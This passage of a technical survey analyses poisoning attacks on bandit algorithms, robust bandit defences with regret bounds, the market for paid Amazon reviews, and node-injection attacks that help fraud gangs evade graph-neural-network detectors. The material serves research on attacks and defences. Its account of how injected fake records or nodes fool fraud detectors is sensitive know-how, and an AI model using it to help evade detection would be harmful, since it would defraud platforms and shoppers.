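Multiplying the first equation by $\rho$ shows that promotion takes $T\rho$ fake records, exactly twice as many as suppression. The attacker therefore uses two thirds of the fake records on the target. The total is of order $T^{2/3}(K\ln T)^{1/3}$, which grows more slowly than $T$ but much faster than the logarithmic totals of the earlier attacks. The table applies these formulas to ten arms with noise of 0.5.

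| Total records $T$ | Lift $\rho$ | Fake ones for the target | Fake zeros for the others | Fakes as share of $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.082 | 82,000 | 41,000 | 12% |
| 100 million | 0.020 | 2.0 million | 1.0 million | 2.9% |
| 10 billion | 0.0045 | 45 million | 23 million | 0.7% |

In a run of a million rounds, the attacker would have to fake roughly one record in eight and put all the fakes in the log before the algorithm starts. An operator would probably notice, particularly if the genuine log is as small as Zeng and colleagues assume.

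They prove that no attack can do substantially better. Let $n$ be the number of fake records for the target and $M$ the number for all other arms. For UCB to choose the target in the last round, some lift $\rho$ must satisfy both requirements, $n\ge T\rho$ and $M\ge9\sigma^2(K-1)\ln T/\rho^2$, apart from smaller terms. Multiplying the square of the first by the second removes $\rho$:

$$n^2M\ge9\sigma^2(K-1)\,T^2\ln T.$$

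For a given value of $n^2M$, the sum $n+M$ is smallest when $n=2M$. Promotion must therefore also account for about two thirds of the cost of any attack whose cost is close to the lowest possible.

This holds when the target's mean is much smaller than $(K\ln T/T)^{1/3}$, which is 0.05 for ten arms and a million records. If the attacker can be confident that the mean is higher, promotion is unnecessary, so the construction adds a single good record for the target and relies on suppression. For a fixed mean, the number of added records then grows only with $K\ln T$. But the attacker has to infer the target's mean from the genuine log. With the same settings and $\delta=0.05$, a target whose recorded rewards average 0.5 needs more than about 130 genuine records before the attacker's cautious estimate rises above zero. With fewer, the attacker has to add enough records for the worst case.

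### Why promotion can be worthwhile

Jun and colleagues rejected promotion because the total change it makes to rewards is proportional to $T$. Raising the target's reward by $\rho$ in each of $T$ rounds adds $T\rho$ in total. This is consistent with the result for warm starts, where the number of fake records in the log is also proportional to $T$ for any fixed $\rho$.

An attacker who relies on promotion alone has to raise the target above the best arm, and that gap stays the same however long the run. In the warm-start attack, suppression brings the other arms down almost to zero, so the target needs only a small lift. The best lift shrinks roughly in proportion to $T^{-1/3}$, which keeps $T\rho$ sublinear. When the target gives no reward, Ma and Zhou's attacker similarly raises the target's reward in each round by an amount that shrinks over time. Jun and colleagues' attacker doesn't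 need promotion, because without a lower limit on rewards the attacker can push every other arm well below the target.

The split between promotion and suppression also depends on how the algorithm explores. Thompson sampling gives the same two thirds, because the spread of its random draws shrinks with the number of records at the same rate as UCB's bonus. Against epsilon-greedy, the attacker only has to cancel the rewards that random exploration brings. If exploration tries each arm at most $B$ times, that takes about $B/\rho$ zeros per arm, and the total becomes

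$$T\rho+\frac{(K-1)B}{\rho}.$$

The two parts are equal at the minimum, so half of the records promote the target. The attack cost is about $2\sqrt{T(K-1)B}$. With ten arms, a million records and an exploration probability of $10/t$ after the first ten rounds, it is about 31,000, a quarter of the number for UCB. In the online attacks of the previous section, epsilon-greedy had a higher attack cost than UCB over long runs. Its cost is lower here, partly because the attacker lets epsilon-greedy choose other arms at random but must keep UCB from ever choosing them.

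### The film that almost nobody liked

Zeng and colleagues tested the warm-start attack on a larger MovieLens collection. They counted ratings of four stars or more as a reward of 1 and lower ratings as 0. The target arm was *Glitter*, which had the lowest non-zero share of positive ratings in the collection (11 of 669). The other arms were the films with the most ratings. Each film started with five genuine records, and the simulation drew later rewards at random according to the film's share of positive ratings.

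UCB chose *Glitter* in every round after the start, in every repetition and for every number of films and rounds tested. As the runs got longer, the number of fake records approached the theoretical minimum, and the target's share of those records approached two thirds.

For comparison, a second attacker had access throughout the run and set every reward of the other films to zero. After a million rounds, UCB was still choosing other films nearly half of the time. Under the formula for suppression with ten films, UCB keeps returning to the other nine until they have about $280/\rho^2$ records between them. Without promotion, $\rho$ is only *Glitter*'s mean of 0.016 plus its small exploration bonus, about 0.024 in total, which gives roughly 480,000 records. Suppression alone therefore works poorly for a target this unpopular, although it works well when the target's genuine rewards are higher.

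The proofs and the experiment assume that the algorithm treats every record in the log as genuine and that the genuine part of the log is small. A larger genuine log would make the averages harder to shift, but it would also reduce the exploration bonuses that the attacker must overcome. Zeng and colleagues do not determine which effect is stronger.

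## Proofs of what a robust bandit algorithm can guarantee

The attacks described so far work because UCB and similar algorithms treat every reward as genuine. A robust bandit algorithm allows for some false rewards and has a proven limit on its regret against any attacker whose changes add up to at most the corruption level $C$. Like a certificate for a graph model, such a proof also covers attacks that nobody has tried yet, but it limits the learner's total regret and doesn't protect any single choice. Most of these proofs assume rewards between 0 and 1 and state the regret in terms of the gaps $\Delta_a$, where $\Delta_a$ is the best arm's mean reward minus that of arm $a$.

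### Several copies of one algorithm

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) starts from an elimination algorithm, which tries all remaining arms in turn and gives each arm's average reward an error margin of about $\sqrt{\ln T/n}$ after $n$ trials. When one arm's average falls below another's by more than the two margins combined, the algorithm permanently drops the arm with the lower average. An attacker can therefore get the best arm dropped by falsifying some of the earliest rewards.

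An operator who knows $C$ can prevent this by adding $C/n$ to each margin. Changes that total $C$ can't shift an average of $n$ rewards by more than $C/n$, so the algorithm keeps the best arm. But the wider margins slow the algorithm down even if nobody attacks it. With $C=64$ and two arms whose means differ by 0.02, the added $C/n$ alone requires about 6,400 trials of each arm.

Lykouris and colleagues wanted an algorithm that doesn't need to know $C$ and learns quickly when there is little corruption. They run about $\log_2T$ copies of the elimination algorithm at once, or 20 for a million rounds. In each round, the algorithm

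1. draws copy $\ell$ with probability $2^{-\ell}$, and gives the small remaining probability to copy 1,
2. lets that copy try whichever of its remaining arms it has tried least, and updates only that copy's averages,
3. removes any arm that the copy drops from all the more frequently sampled copies as well.

Suppose $C=64$. The algorithm draws copy 6 with probability 1/64 in each round, and the attacker has to choose the false rewards without knowing which copy will receive them. The expected corruption in copy 6 is therefore 1. With 95 per cent probability it is no more than about 6, which a small fixed allowance in the copy's margins can absorb. Copies 1 to 5 may drop the best arm, but copy 6 will eventually eliminate the worse arms they keep.

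The delay before copy 6 reaches a decision makes this method expensive. If copy 6 needs 2,000 of its own rounds to reject an arm with a gap of 0.1, about 128,000 rounds pass in total. The faster copies may choose the bad arm in nearly all of them, for a regret of up to 12,800. In general, with probability $1-\delta$, the regret is at most of the order of

$$\sum_{a\ne a^*}\frac{KC\ln(KT/\delta)+\ln T}{\Delta_a}\,\ln\frac{KT}{\delta},$$

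where $a^*$ is the best arm and $K$ the number of arms. Without corruption, this is worse than UCB's bound only by a logarithmic factor. With corruption, $C$ is multiplied by $K$, by $1/\Delta_a$ and by two logarithms.

Running copies also works for infinitely many arms, such as all prices in a range, if similar arms have similar mean rewards. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (2023) uses copies that drop whole regions of arms, and again assumes that the attacker doesn't know the current choice.

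### An algorithm that forgets

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) removed the factor of $1/\Delta_a$. Its algorithm, BARBAR, never drops an arm. It runs in epochs, each roughly four times as long as the last, and chooses arm $a$ at random with probability proportional to $1/\hat\Delta_a^2$, where $\hat\Delta_a$ is its estimate of the gap from the previous epoch. If there are two arms with estimates 1/8 and 1/2, their weights are 64 and 4, so the apparently worse arm still gets one round in 17 on average. At the end of epoch $m$, BARBAR computes new estimates from that epoch's rewards alone and raises any estimate below $2^{-m}$ to that value.

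Because BARBAR discards older rewards, an attacker has to pay for each new deception. In an epoch of $N$ rounds, corruption $C_m$ shifts an average by at most about $2C_m/N$, so hiding a gap of $\Delta$ takes corruption of about $\Delta N/2$. A bad arm that now looks good may fill most of the next epoch. Over $4N$ rounds, that costs the learner $4\Delta N$. The damage and the corruption are both proportional to $\Delta N$, so the gap cancels and the learner loses a fixed multiple of what the attacker spends. With many arms, the next epoch can be up to $K$ times longer still, which gives the bound

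$$O\left(KC+\sum_{a\ne a^*}\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_a}\ln\frac{K\ln T}{\delta}\right).$$

Gupta and colleagues show that BARBAR can actually incur regret on the order of $KC$. If the attacker sets the best arm's rewards to zero for one whole epoch, all arms look equal, and BARBAR pulls each one about $C$ times in the next epoch.

The constants in this method are large. BARBAR schedules at least $1024\ln(8K\log_2T/\delta)$ trials of every arm in its first epoch. Suppose a site has two articles with click rates of 6 and 4 per cent, expects 100 million readers and sets $\delta=0.05$. Even without an attack, BARBAR would show the two articles equally often to about the first 25 million readers, losing around 250,000 clicks. The theorem describes how the loss grows with $C$ and $T$, but an operator would need much smaller constants to use the algorithm in practice.

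No algorithm can avoid a loss proportional to $C$. Gupta and colleagues consider two arms, one that always gives a reward of 0 and one that always gives 1. In each of the first $2C$ rounds, the attacker tosses a coin and swaps the two rewards if it lands heads. The expected corruption is $C$, and during those rounds the arms look identical. A learner who guesses will choose the worse arm half the time and lose $C$ genuine rewards, even if it knows $C$ in advance.

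This limit also applies to algorithms for adversarial bandits, such as Exp3. Their regret is of order $\sqrt T$ whatever the rewards are, but it counts false rewards as if they were real. In the coin-toss example, Exp3 can offset its losses in the genuine rounds with gains in the falsified ones. Those gains are worth nothing to a site whose false clicks come from bots, so Gupta and colleagues argue that regret should count only genuine rewards.

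### The order of moves

An attacker can ruin UCB with total changes to the rewards that grow only as $\ln T$, which is about 14 for a million rounds. A corruption level of 14 would add only a small multiple of $14K$ to BARBAR's regret. This is compatible with Liu and Shroff's theorem that a logarithmic attack works against every algorithm with low regret, because the two results assume that the attacker acts at different points in a round.

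Lykouris and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues assume that the attacker commits before the learner draws an arm. In each round the attacker sees the genuine rewards of all the arms and everything that has happened so far, and then fixes a possibly false reward for every arm. Only then does the learner choose. The corruption level adds up the largest change in each round, whether or not the learner chose that arm:

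$$C_{\text{commit}}=\sum_t\max_a|\tilde r_t(a)-r_t(a)|,\qquad C_{\text{see}}=\sum_t|\tilde r_t(a_t)-r_t(a_t)|.$$

Here $r_t(a)$ is the true reward of arm $a$ and $\tilde r_t(a)$ is the false one. The second sum is the attack cost from the earlier theorems, in which the attacker sees the chosen arm $a_t$ before attacking.

Having to commit before the algorithm picks an arm does not weaken an attacker against UCB. UCB's choices follow from its past rewards, so the attacker can work out which arm is next and change only that arm's reward. BARBAR picks its arms at random, so an attacker who wants to hide the best arm has to change that arm's reward in every round in case BARBAR picks it.

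Suppose BARBAR chooses the better of two arms in only 1,000 of a million rounds, and the attacker lowers its reward by 0.5 each time. An attacker who sees each choice before acting changes rewards by a total of 500. A plan fixed in advance could produce the same false rewards by lowering that arm's reward by 0.5 in every round, but this would count as corruption of 500,000. BARBAR's bound would then exceed the number of rounds and give no useful guarantee. Both theorems are correct, but they measure the corruption from the same attack very differently.

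The right way to count corruption depends on the attacker. Lykouris and colleagues give the example of a bot that makes searches to bring up a rival's advertisement and never clicks on it. The bot has to make each search before it knows which advertisement will appear. A search that brings up a different one is wasted effort, so the count for an attacker who commits first is reasonable. For someone who can rewrite a site's stored records, only the changed records count. Zeng and colleagues point out in *Beyond Reward Suppression* that work on robust bandits has typically assumed a weaker attacker than work on attacks has.

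### What survives an attacker who sees the choice

In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Wang and colleagues work out what a learner can guarantee if the attacker sees each choice. They adapt an earlier result that such an attacker can make an algorithm's regret proportional to $T$ with changes of the order of $R_T$, the algorithm's regret without an attack. BARBAR's regret without an attack grows roughly as $(\ln T)^2$, so changes of that order are enough to make its regret proportional to $T$. The copies used by Lykouris and colleagues also lose their protection, since they rely on the attacker wasting corruption on arms or copies that the learner doesn't draw.

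The elimination algorithm with wider margins survives. Its extra allowance of $C/n$ is large enough whether the attacker acts before or after the choice. An arm with gap $\Delta_a$ drops out after about $\ln T/\Delta_a^2+C/\Delta_a$ trials. Each trial costs $\Delta_a$, so the arm adds about $\ln T/\Delta_a+C$ to the regret, and all the arms together add

$$O\Big(\sum_{a\ne a^*}\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_a}+KC\Big).$$

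Wang and colleagues prove that the factor $K$ is unavoidable here. In their example, one of $K$ arms always pays a small reward and the others pay nothing. The attacker changes the reward to zero whenever the learner picks the good arm. With ten arms, a reward of 0.1 and $C=64$, the attacker can do this 640 times. After 3,200 rounds, at least five arms have been tried no more than 640 times each, and any of them could be the good one. If one of them is, the learner has lost at least 256 in reward. An attacker who commits before the learner chooses an arm benefits less from additional arms. For a learner that knows $C$, Gupta and colleagues obtain a loss of order $C$, without the factor $K$.

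### The price of not knowing the corruption level

The wider margins protect the learner only if the operator's guess is at least as large as the true corruption. If the guess is too low, the attacker may cause the learner to drop the best arm, and the regret can grow in proportion to $T$. Guessing too high makes the margins wider than necessary, which adds regret because the learner takes longer to rule out worse arms.

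Wang and colleagues' algorithm PE-WR divides the run into phases, each twice as long as the last, and assumes less corruption in later phases instead of relying on one guess. With ten arms and a million rounds, it assumes a corruption of 100 at first and later 64, 32, 16 and so on. Once the assumed corruption falls below the true amount $C$, PE-WR may drop the best arm, but by then it tries each arm so often that the attacker can only make it prefer an arm that is nearly as good.

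In the phase where the assumed amount of corruption reaches $C$, each arm gets about $T/(4C)$ trials. Changes totaling $C$ can then shift an arm's average reward by about $4C^2/T$, so playing an arm that much worse than the best for the remaining rounds can lose up to roughly $4C^2$ in reward. The full bound is of order $\sqrt{KT}+KC^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The $C$ term is squared because the algorithm does not know $C$. Suppose an algorithm's regret is at most $T^\alpha+C^\beta$, up to constants. Without an attack, its regret is at most $T^\alpha$, so an attacker who sees the algorithm's choice can make the regret proportional to $T$ with changes of about $T^\alpha$. For the bound to hold under this attack, $T^{\alpha\beta}$ must be at least $T$, so $\beta$ must be at least $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha=1/2$, $\beta$ must be at least 2, which gives the $C^2$ term. The same argument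 shows that no algorithm can guarantee a bound combining a power of $\ln T$ with a power of $C$ against this attacker, although BARBAR has such a guarantee against an attacker who commits before the algorithm chooses.

The table compares the guarantees, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors in the terms that depend on $C$. The example has ten arms and $C=64$, but $C$ is defined differently in the last two rows, where it counts changes to the chosen arm.

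| Attacker | Does the learner know $C$? | Loss due to corruption | In the example | Regret without corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits first | Yes | $C$ | 64 | a power of $\ln T$ |
| Commits first | No | $KC$ | 640 | a power of $\ln T$ |
| Sees the choice | Yes | $KC$ | 640 | $\ln T$ |
| Sees the choice | No | $KC^2$ | 41,000 | $\sqrt{KT}$ |

An attacker who sees the choice can thus defeat PE-WR's guarantee with changes of order $\sqrt T$, about 1,000 in a million rounds. Wang and colleagues also propose running many copies with different guesses and learning which one does best. One version has an expected regret of order $\sqrt{KC}\,T^{2/3}$. With ten arms and a million rounds, this bound is lower than PE-WR's once $C$ exceeds about 215, but at that point both bounds allow a loss of about 460,000.

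### Arms that share parameters

In a linear bandit, one false reward can distort the predictions for many arms. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) assumes a stronger attacker than usual, one who knows the true parameters and sees both the chosen arm and the noise in the reward. According to Rangi, Xu and colleagues in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (2021), the 2020 paper's phased elimination algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt T+C\ln T$ if the learner knows $C$. If the learner doesn't, the bound has an extra $C^2$ term and holds only when $C$ is fairly small. The attack on Robust Phase Elimination described earlier is consistent with this, because its changes total order $T^{4/5}$, far above the $\sqrt T$ at which a $C^2$ term makes the guarantee useless.

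For contextual linear bandits, He and colleagues (2022) used a regression that gives less weight to rewards from unfamiliar contexts, where a single false reward could otherwise dominate the estimate. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints*, report the resulting regret as $d\sqrt T+dC$ for $d$ features and known $C$, apart from logarithmic factors. They also cite a 2024 bound for linear bandits with fixed parameters,

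$$d\sqrt T+\min\{d\,C_{\text{see}},\;\sqrt d\,C_{\text{commit}}\}.$$

With $d = 100$ features, each unit of corruption adds regret on the order of 100 if corruption is measured only on the chosen arm, and on the order of 10 if it is measured as the largest change to any arm. Seeing the learner's choice therefore increases the regret an attacker can cause per unit of corruption by a factor of $\sqrt d$ in this problem.

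### False records of spending

The 2026 paper is about a learner with a limited budget. An advertising platform, for instance, may learn both how well each advertisement works and how much of a client's money it uses. If an attacker makes an expensive advertisement look cheap, the learner both chooses it too often and misjudges how much money is left.

The proposed algorithm, ROPD, widens its error margins for both rewards and spending, puts a price on each resource, and stops when recorded spending nearly reaches the budget. Recorded spending never exceeds the budget, and true spending exceeds it by at most the total corruption of the spending records. If false records hide 400 units of spending, the client can overspend by at most 400 units.

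The regret bound depends on how the algorithm collects its data. Let $\Gamma$ be the operator's upper limit on the corruption. If the algorithm sets aside rounds for exploration, the bound is of order $T^{2/3}+\Gamma T^{1/3}$. If its ordinary choices give enough information about every action, the bound falls to order $\sqrt T+\Gamma$. For a million rounds and $\Gamma=400$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds are 50,000 and 1,400. The operator can't guarantee in advance that the data will satisfy the assumption behind the smaller bound. Both bounds also assume that the attacker commits before the algorithm draws its action.

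### Unfair choices that cost nothing

Low regret does not ensure that the algorithm treats the arms fairly. In *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, Zhang and Wang (2026) study platforms on which each arm is a person or business, such as a video creator who needs viewers. Under their fairness rule, the algorithm may give one creator a higher chance of being shown than another only if the first creator's expected reward is truly higher for that viewer. The rule must hold for all possible viewers and all rounds at once, with high probability.

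An attacker can break this rule with a few false rewards, which can make the platform favour one of two equally good creators from then on without causing any regret. Zhang and Wang prove that an attacker whose corruption budget is constant apart from logarithmic factors can cause a number of unfair decisions proportional to $T$ without changing how fast regret grows, so an operator who monitors only clicks or revenue would miss the unfairness.

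The robust algorithm gives creators equal chances until the data show which one is better, and it requires stronger evidence when the operator expects more manipulation. With linear rewards, its regret is of order $(\ln T)^2+C$, and no fair algorithm can do better in general. Without the fairness rule or corruption, the regret would be of order $\ln T$. For a million rounds, these logarithmic terms are about 191 and 14, ignoring constants. The extra factor of $\ln T$ arises because a fair algorithm has to keep choosing at random until the data establish the order.

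### Checking some of the rewards

All these guarantees fail if the attacker can falsify most of the rewards. Rangi and colleagues therefore let the learner pay to see the genuine reward in some rounds, for example through an audit or a secure connection.

The simplest method from Rangi and colleagues checks every reward while the algorithm searches for the best arm. Once the algorithm has identified an arm as best with enough confidence, it chooses that arm for the rest of the run and ignores all further rewards, so later falsification has no effect. The regret is of order $\sum_a\ln T/\Delta_a$, as without an attack, and the expected number of checks is of order $\sum_a\ln T/\Delta_a^2$. Both bounds hold however many rewards the attacker falsifies. Rangi and colleagues also prove that the number of checks must grow essentially as $\ln T$ to keep regret logarithmic.

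A logarithmic number of checks can still be large. For two articles whose click rates differ by $\Delta = 0.02$, $\ln T/\Delta^2$ is about 35,000 over $T = 10^6$ rounds, before multiplying by any constant. If the gap is 0.1, it is about 1,400. Committing to one arm is also risky where mean rewards change over time, as on a news site. Rangi and colleagues offer a second algorithm, Secure-UCB, which mixes exploration with exploitation throughout the run and has bounds of the same order.

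If the operator can check only $B$ rewards and the attacker can change all the unchecked ones, the learner can't reliably detect gaps between arms smaller than about $\sqrt{K/B}$. It may therefore choose an arm that is worse than the best by about this much in every round. Rangi and colleagues prove that regret of order $T\sqrt{K/B}$ is unavoidable in the worst case. With two arms and 10,000 checks in a million rounds, this regret is about 14,000, up to a constant factor.

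Secure-BARBAR combines checks with BARBAR's random choices for the case where the attacker's total corruption is also limited. It spends the checks early, in equal numbers on each arm, and afterwards doesn't let any estimate move far from the average of the checked rewards. With 5,000 checks per arm, false rewards can pull an estimate at most about 0.02 from that average, plus a sixteenth of the previous gap estimate. Apart from logarithmic factors and the number of arms, the loss due to corruption is

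$$\min\{C,\;T/\sqrt B\},$$

so the checks help only against an attacker with a large budget. With 10,000 checks in a million rounds, the second term is 10,000, and the omitted logarithmic factors raise it roughly thirtyfold.

Secure-BARBAR again requires the attacker to commit before seeing the learner's choice. Rangi and colleagues sketch a similar method for an attacker who sees the choice first, but the learner has to know $C$. They leave open whether a limited number of checks can improve on the $C^2$ loss when the learner doesn't know $C$.

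## Evidence from real platforms and recorded data

The studies described so far tested attacks on benchmark graphs, generated data or recorded ratings. None documents a real attacker using a published method against a deployed graph neural network or bandit algorithm. Outsiders would struggle to detect such an attack. Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* that regulators and other outsiders usually have no access to the private data that platforms use to spot fake reviews. There is direct evidence, however, that sellers on Amazon use the cruder method of paying for favourable reviews.

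### Buying five-star reviews

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) observed the trade in fake reviews from inside the private Facebook groups where sellers advertised their products. Sellers promised to refund the price through PayPal once the buyer had posted a five-star review, and for about 15 per cent of products they added a commission, $6.24 on average. Between late March and October 2020, the researchers found about 23 such groups on a typical day, each with about 16,000 members and 568 new requests a day.

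To make these reviews look genuine, sellers recruit people in the United States who have reviewed products before, ask them to wait ten days before posting and encourage long texts with photos. The reviewer searches Amazon for certain keywords instead of following a link, finds the product by its title or picture and buys it. Each fake review therefore comes with a real search and purchase.

From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants in the Facebook groups picked posts roughly at random and identified about 1,500 products. He and colleagues then tracked these products on Amazon, along with 2,714 competing products. They dated each campaign by the first and last Facebook posts they saw. These dates are imprecise, since ratings began to rise about two weeks before the first post. Most of the products were neither new nor unpopular. The mean rating was 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for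 competitors, and only 94 of the products were in their first month on sale.

The economics explain why sellers bother. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the price left after production costs, $c$ Amazon's commission and $f$ the sales tax and PayPal fee, all as fractions of the price. Without an extra payment to the reviewer, a fake review pays for itself if it brings in at least

$$\frac{1-\lambda+f+c}{\lambda-c}$$

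ordinary sales. With $c=0.08$ and $f=0.095$, a $25 product that costs $15 to make loses the seller about $19.40 per fake review and earns $8 per ordinary sale, so 2.4 extra sales are enough. If the product costs $20 to make, the seller needs 8.1. The calculation leaves out the risk of punishment, but it suggests that cheaply made products gain most from the practice.

### What happened to ratings and sales

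The table shows how the products changed after a campaign began, compared with the eight weeks before it and adjusted for changes over time among competitors. Lower is better for both search position and sales rank.

| Outcome | First two weeks | Following weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of new reviews | +0.11 stars | +0.03 stars |
| Reviews per week | +56% | +38% |
| Search position | −34% | −35% |
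| Sales rank | −23% | −22% |

The later change in ratings is too small to distinguish from zero. Average sales rose from about 16 units a week to roughly 20. But many sellers cut prices and bought advertising at the same time, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the reviews.

Amazon purged reviews in mid-March 2020, which provided a better test. For 74 products whose campaigns started around then, the total number of reviews hardly grew. Their sales rank number rose by about 22 per cent, meaning that sales fell, while the other products' rank number fell by about 16 per cent. Campaigns unaffected by the purge therefore left the rank number about 31 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. (The working paper says 45.5 per cent, which doesn't match its coefficient of −0.375 on the logarithm of the rank.) The comparison group is small, and before statistical matching its products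 were older and had more reviews, but the result supports a real effect on sales.

After sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, sales and ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, but the improvement in search position lasted at least two months. The final version of *The Market for Fake Reviews*, published in 2022, concludes that mostly low-quality products use the practice.

### How far this resembles an attack on a bandit algorithm

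A five-star review from someone who may never have used the product is a false reward for the target arm, with a value within the permitted range. Zeng and colleagues study fake records that closely match this kind of review, and they cite these Amazon sellers as a reason to analyse promotion of the target.

Most of the bandit theorems instead have the attacker lower the rewards of rival arms. In *Detecting fake-review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022), the researchers report seeing sellers buy only positive reviews. A fake negative review of a rival's $25 product would cost a seller about $27, because the rival keeps the money from the sale, and the benefit would be spread over every other competing product. In the theorems, the attack cost of a false zero for a rival is no higher than that of a false five stars for the target.

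The sellers also don't compute an optimal attack. They ask everyone who accepts the offer for five stars, which requires no estimate of mean rewards or exploration bonuses. The study shows that false feedback can raise real sales, but not that anyone steered a bandit algorithm, because it is unknown whether one learned from the reviews. Amazon keeps its sales-rank formula secret, and a product's search position could improve because of the reviews, the reviewers' purchases or the extra advertising. Shoppers read the reviews too, so sales could rise even if the ranking algorithm ignored them.

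Regulators have also acted against fake reviews. In February 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against a weight-loss supplement seller over fake Amazon reviews, and in May 2020 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation into misleading reviews.

### Simulated fraud gangs on recorded graphs

For graph models, the closest evidence comes from simulated attacks on real fraud data. Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, used 16,488 news articles, 45,900 Yelp reviews and 122,792 medical insurance claims from an unnamed insurer. They grouped known frauds into gangs by metadata or by links in the graph. The simulated attacker injected new nodes to make an already trained detector classify a gang's existing frauds as benign.

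The MonTi attack creates all the new nodes at once. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, receives the gang's nodes, some nearby nodes and a random starting vector for each new node. It outputs the new nodes' features and a score for every possible new edge. Each new node gets at least one edge to the gang, and the rest of the edge budget goes to the highest-scoring edges. Training uses a surrogate model, so the attacker needs the graph and some of the labels but not the detector's weights.

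The attack added new nodes equal in number to 5 per cent of the gang and its direct neighbours combined, or 20 per cent on the insurance graph, with a cap for large gangs. The table shows the percentage of frauds that three purpose-built fraud detectors missed before and after the attack, which used a GCN as the surrogate.

| Graph | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 48.0 → 88.4 | 55.6 → 89.4 | 21.7 → 41.3 |
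| Yelp reviews | 29.8 → 55.6 | 59.1 → 94.2 | 28.0 → 29.6 |
| Insurance claims | 16.4 → 18.6 | 16.2 → 19.8 | 15.7 → 27.3 |

Some of these detectors performed poorly even without an attack. PC-GNN, for example, missed more than half of the fraudulent reviews. On the insurance graph, the attacks barely affected two of the detectors, and an older attack slightly outperformed MonTi against PC-GNN, although Choi and colleagues say that MonTi beat every alternative. An ordinary GCN was far more vulnerable on that graph. When the attacker also used a GCN as the surrogate, the share of frauds the detector missed rose from 27.7 to 99.5 per cent.

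Matching the surrogate to the victim didn't always help. Against CARE-GNN on the Yelp graph, MonTi reached 31.9 per cent with CARE-GNN as the surrogate and 55.6 per cent with a GCN. An attacker who knows which type of detector is in use may therefore gain little without a good way to search for its weaknesses.

Larger gangs seemed much more dangerous on the news graph. The attack raised CARE-GNN's miss rate from 48 to 59 per cent when a gang and its neighbours numbered at most ten, and from 55 to 99 per cent when they numbered more than 1,000. But the attack budget also grew with this number, up to the cap, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a larger gang from that of a larger budget.

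### Who can add or delete an edge

Choi and colleagues chose node injection because changing existing links requires privileged access. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) gives the same reason. In *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026), which studies graphs of entities such as wallets, users and reviewers, the attacker controls a new node's features and edges but not the existing nodes around it. The survey *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025) describes an attack that places one new fake account next to an existing one so that both escape detection.

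Even an attacker who can create nodes may not be free to choose their edges. In the news graph, two articles are linked if several of the same Twitter users have shared both. To create such a link, a gang needs several accounts to share both articles, and those accounts' other posts may create links the gang doesn't want. MonTi, however, chooses each edge separately and may give a new node dozens of them. It also sets each of an article's 768 feature values anywhere within the range found in the data, whereas a gang would have to write an article that produced those values.

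Attackers in financial networks face different limits. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* compares a money launderer with an unconstrained attacker who can redirect any transaction to almost any account. The paper calls the unconstrained attacker implausible, because nobody can redirect lawful payments between accounts they don't control. The same percentage budget also allows far more changes when it applies to all transactions than when it applies only to illicit ones, which are rare. Training against the unconstrained attacker improved robustness but lowered a standard measure of detection quality on clean data by 2.0 to 6.5 percentage points. However, the paper assumes that even the launderer knows the detector's weights and all the labels, which few criminals would.

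Some edges are hard to avoid. In their 2022 paper, He and colleagues link two Amazon products if they have a reviewer in common. Products with fake reviews form tight clusters in this network because their sellers recruit from the same relatively small pool of reviewers. To escape the cluster, a seller would need reviewers who work for no other seller, and the seller can't delete the links a shared reviewer has already created.

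Using only features of this network, a classifier caught 80 per cent of the products that bought reviews and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the others. A classifier using only text features caught 56 per cent and wrongly flagged 7 per cent. If only one product in twenty bought reviews, about four in five of the products flagged by the network classifier would be innocent. The researchers argue that the network features are costly to manipulate, but they didn't test the classifier against sellers who try to manipulate them. They also warn that if Amazon banned every flagged seller, people could get a competitor banned by buying fake five-star reviews for it.

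### What attackers see and when the platform learns

The attacker in Jun and colleagues' paper sees every choice the algorithm makes and changes the reward before the algorithm receives it. An Amazon seller can look up a product's search position, but can learn little from it about what the site shows each shopper or how it weighs each review. The theorems also require the attacker to correct an arm's average after every trial, which a seller couldn't do because of the ten-day wait before posting. An attack would be easier to carry out if it were planned in advance or simply added more false rewards than necessary.

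Updating in batches can help either the attacker or the platform. An attacker with access to the stored records can study a whole day's data before changing it, as in Liu and Shroff's attack. An attacker who can only add reviews can't see that data, and the platform has time to inspect new records before it learns from them.

Amazon eventually deleted about 43 per cent of the reviews of products whose sellers were seen buying reviews, but half of the deletions came more than 53 days after posting, while the median review-buying campaign lasted six days. He and colleagues couldn't see reviews that Amazon blocked before publication, so its filters may be more effective than these figures suggest. Deleting a review also leaves the reviewer's purchase in the records, and a ranking algorithm that has already learned from the review may still be influenced by it.

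### What recorded data can show

A site's log contains rewards only for the arms the site chose. To test another bandit algorithm on the log, researchers can replay the events in order and keep only those in which the algorithm makes the same choice as the site did. If the site chose among ten articles at random, about one event in ten would be kept. Researchers could then falsify the rewards in these events to test whether an attack still works when click rates change during the day or readers differ in ways that a simple simulation leaves out.

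The clicks in a replay are already fixed, so it can't show how people and the platform would respond to an attack. It also can't show whether an attacker could gain access to the rewards. On Amazon, fake reviews led more people to buy the products, and a larger share of the reviews then gave one star. The MovieLens experiments have a similar limitation, because promoting an unpopular film doesn't change its approval rate.

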